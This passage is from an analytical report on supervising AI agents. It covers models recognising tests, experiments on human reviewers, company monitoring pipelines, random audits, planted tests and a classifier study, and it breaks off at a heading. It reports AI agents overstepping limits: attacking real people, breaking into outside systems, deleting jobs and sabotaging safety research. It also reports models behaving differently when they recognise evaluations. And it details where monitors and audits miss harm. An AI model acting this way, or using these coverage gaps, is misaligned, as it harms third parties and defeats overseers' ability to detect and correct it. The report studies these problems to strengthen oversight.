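Anthropic's later models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. But the later models were also much better at noticing tests of whether they would stay within their limits, so Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the fall to better behaviour. The models may have improved, or they may be recognising the tests, as employees do when they have learned the style of a supplier's simulated phishing emails.

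GPT-5.5's score of zero has a different weakness. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited practical obstacles to an attack, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack thinking that nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra's 32% could therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real people. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test.

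A model's answers about whether an action is harmful don't reliably show whether it will take that action. The researchers replayed the July incident with simulated tools, adding facts to the model's notes that showed the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four facts added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16 added, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three runs out of 25. Six of the seven models they tested this way often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Similarly, employees' scores on a phishing quiz can differ from how they handle phishing emails in a full inbox.

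Test environments can contain clues that they are tests, as simulated phishing emails can in their headers. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that the institute ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, in spring 2026. Despite some countermeasures, the agent learned the institute's name and identified one of its operators. In tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued a sabotage attempt, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. UK AISI advises caution with these results, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations.

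Anyone measuring an oversight tool with staged tests has to allow for the possibility that the agent recognises the tests. If a company installs a classifier and upgrades its agent in the same quarter, harmful actions in the tests may fall because the new agent recognises that it is being tested, rather than because of the classifier. Unlike a phishing team, researchers can read their subject's reasoning, but that reasoning may leave things out. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of such a test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered 45% of the time that its behaviour was being tested.

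## Experiments on people who supervise AI agents

Researchers can test human supervisors by scripting the agent, so that every participant sees the same bad actions and the researchers know how many there are to catch. In ordinary use, nobody knows that number. These experiments usually involve a few dozen people and an hour or less of simulated work. They are closer in size and realism to the early laboratory studies of phishing than to the San Diego trial.

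### Rules that users write in advance

People who are tired of approval prompts might prefer to decide once, in advance, what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea in August 2026. Yan preregistered the experiment, choosing the outcomes and the analysis before collecting the data.

The participants were US residents who worked outside the software industry and earned $10 for about 11 minutes. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, meaning nobody had asked for them. The overreach included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

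One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred ten of them to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by writing four rules that set whether the assistant should always go ahead, ask first or never act. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

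In the initial randomised sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). They also blocked 19.0 points less than the group with the model. But only 16 of the 94 had written rules, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone, bringing the total to 113. In this larger sample, the gaps were 20.1 points (8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8). Only the gap with one-by-one approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

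| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User writes rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but the 19 extra people joined later and weren't randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the rest. They blocked somewhat more overreach than the first 16, which narrowed the gap. If each design was equally likely to be assigned, a group as small as the original 16 would very rarely arise by chance, even allowing for the six people Yan excluded. Some people may have quit at the extra step of writing rules, so the 16 who stayed may not be a fair sample either.

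The rules protected people poorly mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 245 overreach actions this group faced, the rules blocked 31 automatically and let 15 through. The other 199 triggered approval prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Even for private information, only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", which would have stopped every case of overreach without blocking any useful action. They couldn't have known that in advance, and "ask first" looks like the cautious choice.

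Trained staff in the first Swiss trial also did worse than untrained staff, although their training seemed just as sensible as these rules. People here reported feeling in control with all three designs, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

### Why the approval rates do not show cause

When an overreach action did produce a prompt, people who had written rules approved the action 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for those asked to review every action and 46.1% for those with the model. The higher rate may not mean that writing rules makes people careless at the prompt.

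Yan labels this comparison exploratory and warns against reading it as causal. The other two groups saw prompts for all seven overreach actions, but people who wrote rules saw prompts only for the actions they had marked "ask first". Those who most disliked an action could forbid it in advance, so their refusals were not counted.

For example, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action (35%) let the assistant read their bank transactions, compared with 15 of the 23 rule-writers who saw the prompt (65%). Another 12 rule-writers didn't see the prompt because ten had already forbidden the action and two had already allowed it. Counting all 35 rule-writers, 17 (49%) allowed it, so more than half of the apparent 30-point gap came from differences in who saw the prompt.

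This doesn't explain everything. Thirty-one of the 35 rule-writers saw the prompt about announcing their trip publicly, and 15 approved it. Even if the other four had all forbidden it, 43% of the group would have let the post go out, compared with 21% of those asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, as the training page did for some Swiss employees. The experiment can't test that explanation, because the designs also differed in how many prompts people saw and when they decided.

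The overall blocking rates include all seven actions for every person, so they avoid the selection problem and are the right figures for comparing the designs. But they can't be used to identify which feature of the rules design caused its poor result.

### Approved overreach is not always harm

Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the study counts as overreach but users may well welcome. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. Rule-writers were later prompted about 56 overreach actions that matched situations where they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but this gap between what people say and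 what they do resembles the one between what employees know about phishing and what they click on.

The group with the model shows that a tool's effect depends heavily on what happens after it finds a problem. The model sent all seven overreach actions to people, who approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything it sent to them would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the 11 necessary actions. An action classifier that blocks by default makes roughly this trade. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much damage the overreach would do and how easily the user can restart a blocked task.

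In a real product, user-written rules might protect people less than they did here, because software would have to work out which rule applies. Yan assigned the categories by hand for the experiment but also built a classifier to do it. In a simulation with "never" rules, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

### Flawed work that passes its checks

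Supervisors who review finished work have a different task, because the work may contain nothing that looks like a risky action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail and a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

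Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking of the code beyond the compulsory tests, but their checks often could not have revealed the defect.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
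|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the error. Testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A participant had to think of refunds as a possible source of error before testing could help.

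Attention is the weak point here, as it was in phishing training, but in a different way. San Diego's staff mostly closed the training page within seconds, while these programmers read the code but often looked for the wrong thing. That makes attention hard to measure from activity. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded typing, eye movements and heart rate. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably identified the people who found the defect. Those who found it spent a larger share of their time not typing and took longer (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that time must have gone on repairing the code.

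The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, much as click rates vary between phishing lures. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although each of those groups had only six or seven people.

Visible failures may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This resembles the theory that phishing training is a reminder that wears off, though here the effect would have faded after a single correct task. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and the two sequences used partly different tasks.

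Participants also improved during the session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Before the second half, they saw which of their earlier solutions were wrong. They then checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Everyone received this feedback, so the improvement could have come from either the feedback or practice. If feedback was the cause, it would be an easy way to train reviewers.

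### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people supervise an AI agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors. The 16 test sites each contained one trap, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data or a false claim that registration was compulsory. Twenty-two people did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause. They let a recording continue to approve what the agent was doing, or skipped it to refuse.

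According to the paper's text, supervision improved results in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two declines. Averaged across the tasks, people avoided the trap 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's decision changes a task's result by about nine percentage points.

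Much of the improvement may have come from the agent. The experiment compared a supervised agent with people working alone, but a buyer would want to compare the supervised agent with the same agent unsupervised. Tang and colleagues had earlier run Operator by itself on the same sites. It avoided 11 of the traps and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The table shows their results for people separately for these two groups of traps.

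| Traps | People working alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that Operator had avoided by itself | 90% avoided | 98% avoided |
| 5 where Operator had stopped to ask | 33% avoided | 54% avoided |

If the recordings followed the pattern of the earlier runs, supervisors had little to do in the first 11 tasks. In the other five, the agent recognised that it needed a decision, and supervisors still fell into the trap nearly half the time. They did worst on the unnecessary registration, which only 25% avoided.

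Supervisors often avoided traps by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This caution is useful, but it doesn't require them to recognise the manipulation. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Interviews suggest one reason is that following the agent narrowed their view of the page. Several people had looked only at the product the agent chose, and one said that they "did not even see other ones".

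### Plans and clearer displays

A supervisor can also shape the work before the agent starts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people used agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in what people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping those actions once they could see them.

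Planning can reduce harm even if supervisors stop the same share of problematic actions. Suppose an agent would take ten such actions and its supervisor would stop half, leaving five. If planning reduces the ten to six and the supervisor still stops half, only three get through. A test that stages the same ten actions for everyone would miss this benefit, because planning can't prevent scripted actions. Scripted experiments are therefore well suited to measuring how people respond to problems, but not how often problems arise.

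Chen and colleagues also found that whether people intervened depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. Closer involvement alone was not enough, and no strategy was best on every measure of what users thought.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that tried displaying an agent's work more clearly. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent system that lists each step it takes. In the first study, people working with the agent got a wrong result in 16 of 31 completed attempts. One participant read in the log that three items had been added to a shopping cart and believed it, although only two had.

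The researchers then compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. A list of what the task required did best, and a flowchart of the agent's process did worst. The researchers included the list in a new display that also stated the agent's assumptions.

In the final study, people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with the new display than with the old one. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not regard as meaningful, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a useful improvement. When people overlooked an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than they were with the old display. Faster review is useful if people have hundreds of results to check, but an organisation that judged the display by its staff's confidence would overestimate the protection it gave.

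### What supervisors need

Experiments can count how many errors people miss, but they are less good at showing what would have helped. Passi and Singh looked for this in a computational biology laboratory, in fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. The laboratory was testing whether coding agents could do routine scientific analysis. From the fieldwork and earlier research, they argue that a supervisor needs four things:

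- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail
- **Observation** of its intermediate steps as well as its results
- **Control** over its tools, its data and what it may do
- **Intervention** early enough to prevent or repair the damage

Supervising an agent on a task about fruit flies required both knowledge and observation. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with a light on and off, then average across the group. Its figures were within the permitted margin of error, so it would have passed. The scientists discovered only by reviewing its steps that it had used one fly to represent all of them, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. A supervisor who checked only the answer would have approved a method that could fail badly on the next set of flies.

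In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher first checked a simple graph to see whether the left and right legs alternated, as they should. This was a quick way to spot a serious mistake while there was still time to fix it, but it couldn't reveal every mistake. For example, one programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so moving data between them can shift every label by a frame while the graph still looks right. A researcher has to know about that problem to look for it.

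Controlling an agent also involves a trade-off. The laboratory's scientists argued over how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. If they wrote short instructions, the agent made its own assumptions, but writing long ones meant doing much of the thinking they had hoped to delegate.

Time may be the scarcest resource for people who supervise AI agents. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question. Reading the 7,230-word record would take about half an hour, which is probably longer than many people would need to look up the answer.

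This evidence comes from one laboratory, whose staff mostly reviewed records after the agents had finished. It shows how supervision can fail, but not how often it does or whether supplying the four things would improve it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) offers some support from interviews with 17 experienced developers. It describes supervision that began before the agent ran, with limits on what the agent could do and joint work on its plan, and continued through to a final review.

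The four things are probably not enough. The people in Yan's experiment who were asked to approve each action had a plain description of it and a button to refuse it, and they still let through 40% of the overreach. Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers did much worse with dangerous commands, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

Part of the problem may be motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) draws on an account of oversight in which supervisors must be alert and want to do the job properly, as well as have the knowledge and power to intervene. In the paper's workshops, small groups had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The workshops did not involve AI agents or measure performance, but employees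 checking a full inbox for phishing would recognize the difficulty.

Long-term supervision could be harder still. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that relying on agents weakens the skills and attention needed to supervise them. They recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't test these proposals. Among the programmers that Dissanayake and colleagues studied, those who often delegated work to agents were neither better nor worse at finding silent defects. But the study compared different programmers in a session of six short tasks, so it can't show whether any individual's skills had declined over time.

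## Records and planted tests from monitors in use

A company that monitors its own agents has millions of records of real work, far more than any experiment with a few dozen supervisors could produce. But it has no list of the harmful actions in those records, so it has to estimate how many its monitor missed. Most of the figures that AI companies publish are little help with that estimate.

### From a record to a response

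GovAI calls this kind of oversight offline monitoring, because it happens after the agent has acted. The monitor flags suspicious records, and filters then discard some of the flags, mainly to spare people from false alarms. Human reviewers read the rest, judge whether the behaviour is concerning and decide what to do. A harmful case gets a response only if it gets through every stage.

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 harmful records in a year. Each percentage in this invented example is a share of the records that reach that stage.

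| Stage | Share that gets through | Harmful records left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the record | 99% | 990 | 10 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 891 | 99 |
| The filters keep the flag | 70% | 624 | 267 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 80% | 499 | 125 |

The company acts on only about half of the harmful cases, although its monitor flags 90% of those it reads. Raising the monitor's rate to 99% would increase the share it acts on to 55%, while raising the filters' rate from 70% to 90% would increase it to 64%. A company that tests only its monitor would not know that the filters were the bigger problem.

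Multiplying the rates can mislead if the company measured each stage on a different set of test records. Records that reach reviewers through the monitor and the filters tend to be the more blatant ones, so reviewers would probably escalate a larger share of them than of a fresh set. Sending the same test records through the whole pipeline avoids this problem.

Monitoring 99% of records may also cover much less than 99% of harmful cases. If the unread 1% came from the riskiest work and contained 30% of the harmful cases, the company would act on only 35% of all harmful cases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at OpenAI. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic in one category of agent activity went unmonitored. In July 2026, its models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,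 during internal cybersecurity tests that OpenAI's monitors did not cover. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to more of its tests.

The records can be incomplete. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because some sessions ended early or their computing environments reset. A monitor that read every transcript would still have missed some of what the agents did.

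After a monitor finds a problem, somebody has to fix it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool had flagged that something was wrong, but no response removed the error. The study included only failed runs, so it would have left out most cases in which a flag led to a repair. The 31% figure therefore doesn't measure how often flags fail to lead to a repair across all runs.

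### What companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are records written to contain the kind of harmful action that a model with bad goals might take. When GovAI carried out its study, these were the only two companies it knew of that had published anything about their offline monitoring. It concluded that outsiders could not judge how well either company's system worked overall, and it made five recommendations:

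1. Report the share of model outputs that the company monitors, for each type of use.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.
3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks the company is worried about.

Anthropic has since published some of the coverage figures for its monitors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, lists rates that vary by type of traffic. One monitor reads every response with extended reasoning from common agent software. Another reads 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other tool-use traffic, and 0.02% of everything else.

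A 0.2% sample can show roughly how common a frequent problem is, since 30 cases in the sample would suggest about 15,000 in total. It is poor at catching a rare one, because 499 out of 500 records never reach the monitor. ai.rud.is reports that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It also acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of the records from its model evaluations.

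Much less is public about the later stages. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% for its monitoring, but has not extensively evaluated the stages in which a model summarises the flagged records and people review them. It also sometimes changes its filters without checking how many harmful cases the new version discards. In a separate case, Anthropic found that people had dismissed some correct automated flags on faulty training tasks for its models as false positives, which kept those tasks in use for longer. Reviewing a training task is different from reviewing an agent's session, but both require a person to decide whether a flag is worth pursuing.

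Google DeepMind published its own plans in June 2026 in *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026). The company says it measures the share of traffic it monitors, the share of misaligned behaviour it catches and the time it takes to respond. These measures cover much of what GovAI asked for, but the announcement gives no values for them.

Individual incidents give some idea of detection times. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January, about seven months earlier. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. Even two hours is long enough to copy a database, so an average detection time is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly the harm occurs. Shah and Flynn propose reviewing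 low-risk, reversible actions after the fact and blocking the most dangerous ones before they run.

### Few alerts do not mean few events

A monitor may produce few alerts because the agents are behaving well or because it is missing their bad behavior. If a company's alerts halved in the month it changed its filters, it could not tell which explanation was right unless it had tested the new filters.

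In an extreme case, a monitor produces no alerts because it is not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a filter, meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, that did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. The setting that disabled the filter also disabled its log, so about 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges without any recorded flags. According to ai.rud.is, a classifier that Anthropic later ran over the transcripts it had kept flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate safety testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This filter screened people rather than agents, but a manager watching the number of alerts from an agent monitor could be misled in the same way if the monitor were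 off.

ai.rud.is also describes an incident with an agent at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started several others, which the monitors did not cover either, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent that had quietly copied the same data might have gone unnoticed.

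### Agreement with employees' reports

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

Suppose agents produce 100 harmful records, of which 20 are obvious and 80 are subtle. Employees report ten of the obvious ones. The monitor catches all 20 obvious records and 20 of the subtle ones. It gets a perfect score when tested against the ten records that employees reported, but it misses 60% of the harmful records.

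Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two searches to estimate how much both have missed. If the two searches are independent and the monitor finds everything employees found, the monitor has probably found nearly everything. In this example, the method gives an estimate of 40 harmful records when there are actually 100. The estimate is too low because the searches are not independent, since the cases employees notice are also the easiest for the monitor to find.

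Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI found its monitors outperformed employees' reports. If so, the monitors catch problems that staff would not notice by themselves, which is a good reason to run them. But the comparison does not show how many problems both the monitors and the staff miss.

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models raises the same difficulty. When Anthropic widened the search, it found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. If those four were a random sample of all incidents, a search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. But Anthropic had already found these four, so they were probably easier to detect than any that remain.

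### Random audits of unflagged records

The most direct way to learn what a monitor misses is to have people read a random sample of the records it did not flag. If they read 3,000 and find nothing harmful, they can rule out only rates above about 1 harmful record in 1,000, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 would contain no harmful records about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.0497), and 10 million unflagged records would include about 10,000 harmful ones.

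If an audit finds no harmful cases, the highest plausible rate of harmful cases is about three divided by the number of records read. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. To rule out more than 100 harmful cases in 10 million records, the company would need to read 300,000 records and find no harmful cases. At five minutes per record, that would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for a dozen people.

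These calculations assume that the auditors recognise every harmful record. If they recognise only 80%, the limit for the 3,000-record audit rises from 10,000 cases to 12,500. Using a model to read the records would make a large audit affordable, but a model similar to the monitor might overlook the same cases.

A small audit can still reveal that a monitor is bad. If the auditors found two harmful records among the 3,000, they would estimate about 6,700 in the full 10 million, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 800 to 24,000. If the monitoring system had led to 500 other confirmed cases over the same period, it would have missed about 93% of the total. Even if the true number were only 800, it would have missed more than 60%.

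Auditors can learn more by concentrating on the records where harm would matter most. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million records come from agents that can change live systems. If auditors found no harmful cases in a random sample of 3,000 from that group, they could estimate an upper limit of about 100 harmful cases in the whole group. The sample would not cover the other 9.9 million records, but most of those may come from agents that can do little damage. Srikumar and Nguyen likewise recommend more monitoring for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meeting notes.

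A purely random audit is almost useless for finding the rarest events. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, which consisted of seven test runs. If each run produced one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had only about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. Anthropic instead had Claude read only the transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This made the search feasible, but it could have missed incidents that left none of the expected signs.

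### Thousands of false alarms

When harmful records are rare, reviewers also have to check many false alarms. Suppose a million records contain ten harmful ones, and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier on ordinary work. The monitor flags about 4,000 harmless records. If it also catches nine of the ten harmful ones, only about one alert in 445 points to a harmful record.

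Reviewing all 4,009 alerts at ten minutes each would take one person about 17 weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's filters pass about 50 sessions a week to its reviewers. At that pace, reviewing the alerts would take about 80 weeks.

Filters can be worth using even if they discard some real cases. Suppose filters reduce the 4,000 false alarms to 50 and keep six of the nine real alerts. Reviewers then have 56 alerts to read, about one in nine of them real. The filters have discarded three harmful cases that the monitor caught, but reviewers facing all 4,009 alerts might well have missed more than three. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones.

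For the same reason, a company needs a large test to measure a monitor's false-alarm rate. If the monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless records, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless records.

The false-alarm rate also depends on what the company is looking for, so companies can report very different rates for similar monitors. Shah and Flynn report that Google DeepMind analysed a million coding tasks by its agents and that most of the events its monitoring system flagged did not come from hostile intent. Often the agent had misunderstood the request or been too eager to complete it. A team looking only for sabotage might count these flags as false alarms, while one trying to prevent data loss would count many of them as successes.

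### Planted tests

Planted tests work even when real harmful actions are rare, because the company already knows the right answer. Staff write a record of a harmful action, or stage one where it can do no damage, and insert it among the real records without telling the reviewers. They can see whether the monitor flags it, whether it gets through the filters, whether a reviewer escalates it and how long this takes. If reviewers escalate 100 out of 200 planted records, the pipeline catches about half of such cases (95% confidence interval 43% to 57%), and this estimate doesn't depend on how rare the real ones are. Planting similar records before and after a change to the filters would also help explain a sudden fall in alerts.

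The result of a planted test applies only to cases like the planted ones. A company that plants deliberate sabotage learns little about how often it would catch an overeager agent that deleted the wrong files, which may be the more common problem. Testers also have few real examples of sabotage to copy. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) examines how a monitor's measured miss rate changes with the choice of staged attacks when the real harmful behaviour is still unknown. Because the average miss rate depends on the mix of planted cases, reporting the rate for each type alongside the average is a partial remedy.

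The monitor must also have the same information in the test as it has in use. Charnock and colleagues cite a study by METR in which giving monitors access to the agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. A company that tested its monitor with the reasoning but used it without the reasoning would greatly overestimate its protection.

If staff hand a planted record straight to the monitor, they don't test whether the monitor would have received it in normal use. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found that it missed the work of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed the fault within a day of learning about it. A record placed directly in the monitor's queue could not have revealed this fault. To test coverage, evaluators have to run harmless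 agent activity through the live system and check that the monitor receives it.

Human reviewers can learn to recognise planted records, much as employees learn the style of a supplier's phishing tests. If a team reads 50 alerts a week and ten were planted by the same writer, it may soon escalate all ten without getting better at spotting real cases. Using several writers and formats would make this less likely. Even reviewers who can't tell which records are planted may read more carefully because they know that some are. A short test would then overstate how well they normally perform, but if the company plants records permanently, the extra care becomes part of normal practice.

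An agent can also recognise a staged task and behave better than usual, which would leave the monitor with little to catch. Written records avoid that problem because no agent has to misbehave for the test to work, but they contain only the kinds of harm their writers thought of.

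## Tests run or paid for by the seller

Anthropic also used a planted test on people as part of its case for having a classifier decide for them. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic supported the change with four studies, two that it ran itself and two that it arranged with outside firms.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to hope for good results. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more code changes, and that models built for long tasks are more practical when they can run for hours. But its interests are mixed, because a serious accident under the new default would also do it great harm.

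### One dangerous command each

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

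The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Because both judged the same commands, each tester's decision can be paired with the classifier's. Anthropic published the totals and the counts for both kinds of disagreement, so readers can calculate the counts for both kinds of agreement by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
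| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both reviewers stopped 137 of the dangerous commands and both let 110 through, so only the 806 commands they disagreed on can be used to compare them. The classifier was right on 800 of those. If the reviewers were equally good, each would have been right on about half, so chance can't explain this result. With the classifier deciding, 116 dangerous commands would have got through instead of 910, a reduction of 87%. KnowBe4's benchmark shows the same percentage fall, but here both reviewers judged the same commands, so easier test cases can't explain the reduction.

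The table also suggests that a person would add little as a second check. If the testers had reviewed every command the classifier let through, they would have stopped six more, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because some of the missed commands also looked harmless to the testers.

These testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. They also couldn't know things about the files that a developer might, such as that a folder about to be deleted holds the only copy of a colleague's work. But people who know that somebody is evaluating them may pay more attention than usual.

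Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible reason, but it would explain only part of the fall if the people who got through 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, which they may have been.

The study planted only plainly dangerous commands, so it did not test for the misjudgements about permission behind most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March. Anthropic also does not say how many different commands the test used. With 1,000, the 89% would be a fairly precise estimate for commands of this type, but with only ten it would depend heavily on which ten the researchers chose, however many testers saw each one.

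A bigger omission is the false-alarm rate. Anthropic reports no results for harmless commands in this study, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block. It offers this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but the number of blocks alone isn't enough to establish either claim.

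The comparison also depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic set out to compare it with "an average user clicking through prompts". Such users approve 97% of these prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People often reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the 39% figure suggests that they do read requests that concern a real decision. The study did not test manual approval with fewer and more important prompts, which might have performed much better than 13.6%.

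### Serious harm in flagged sessions

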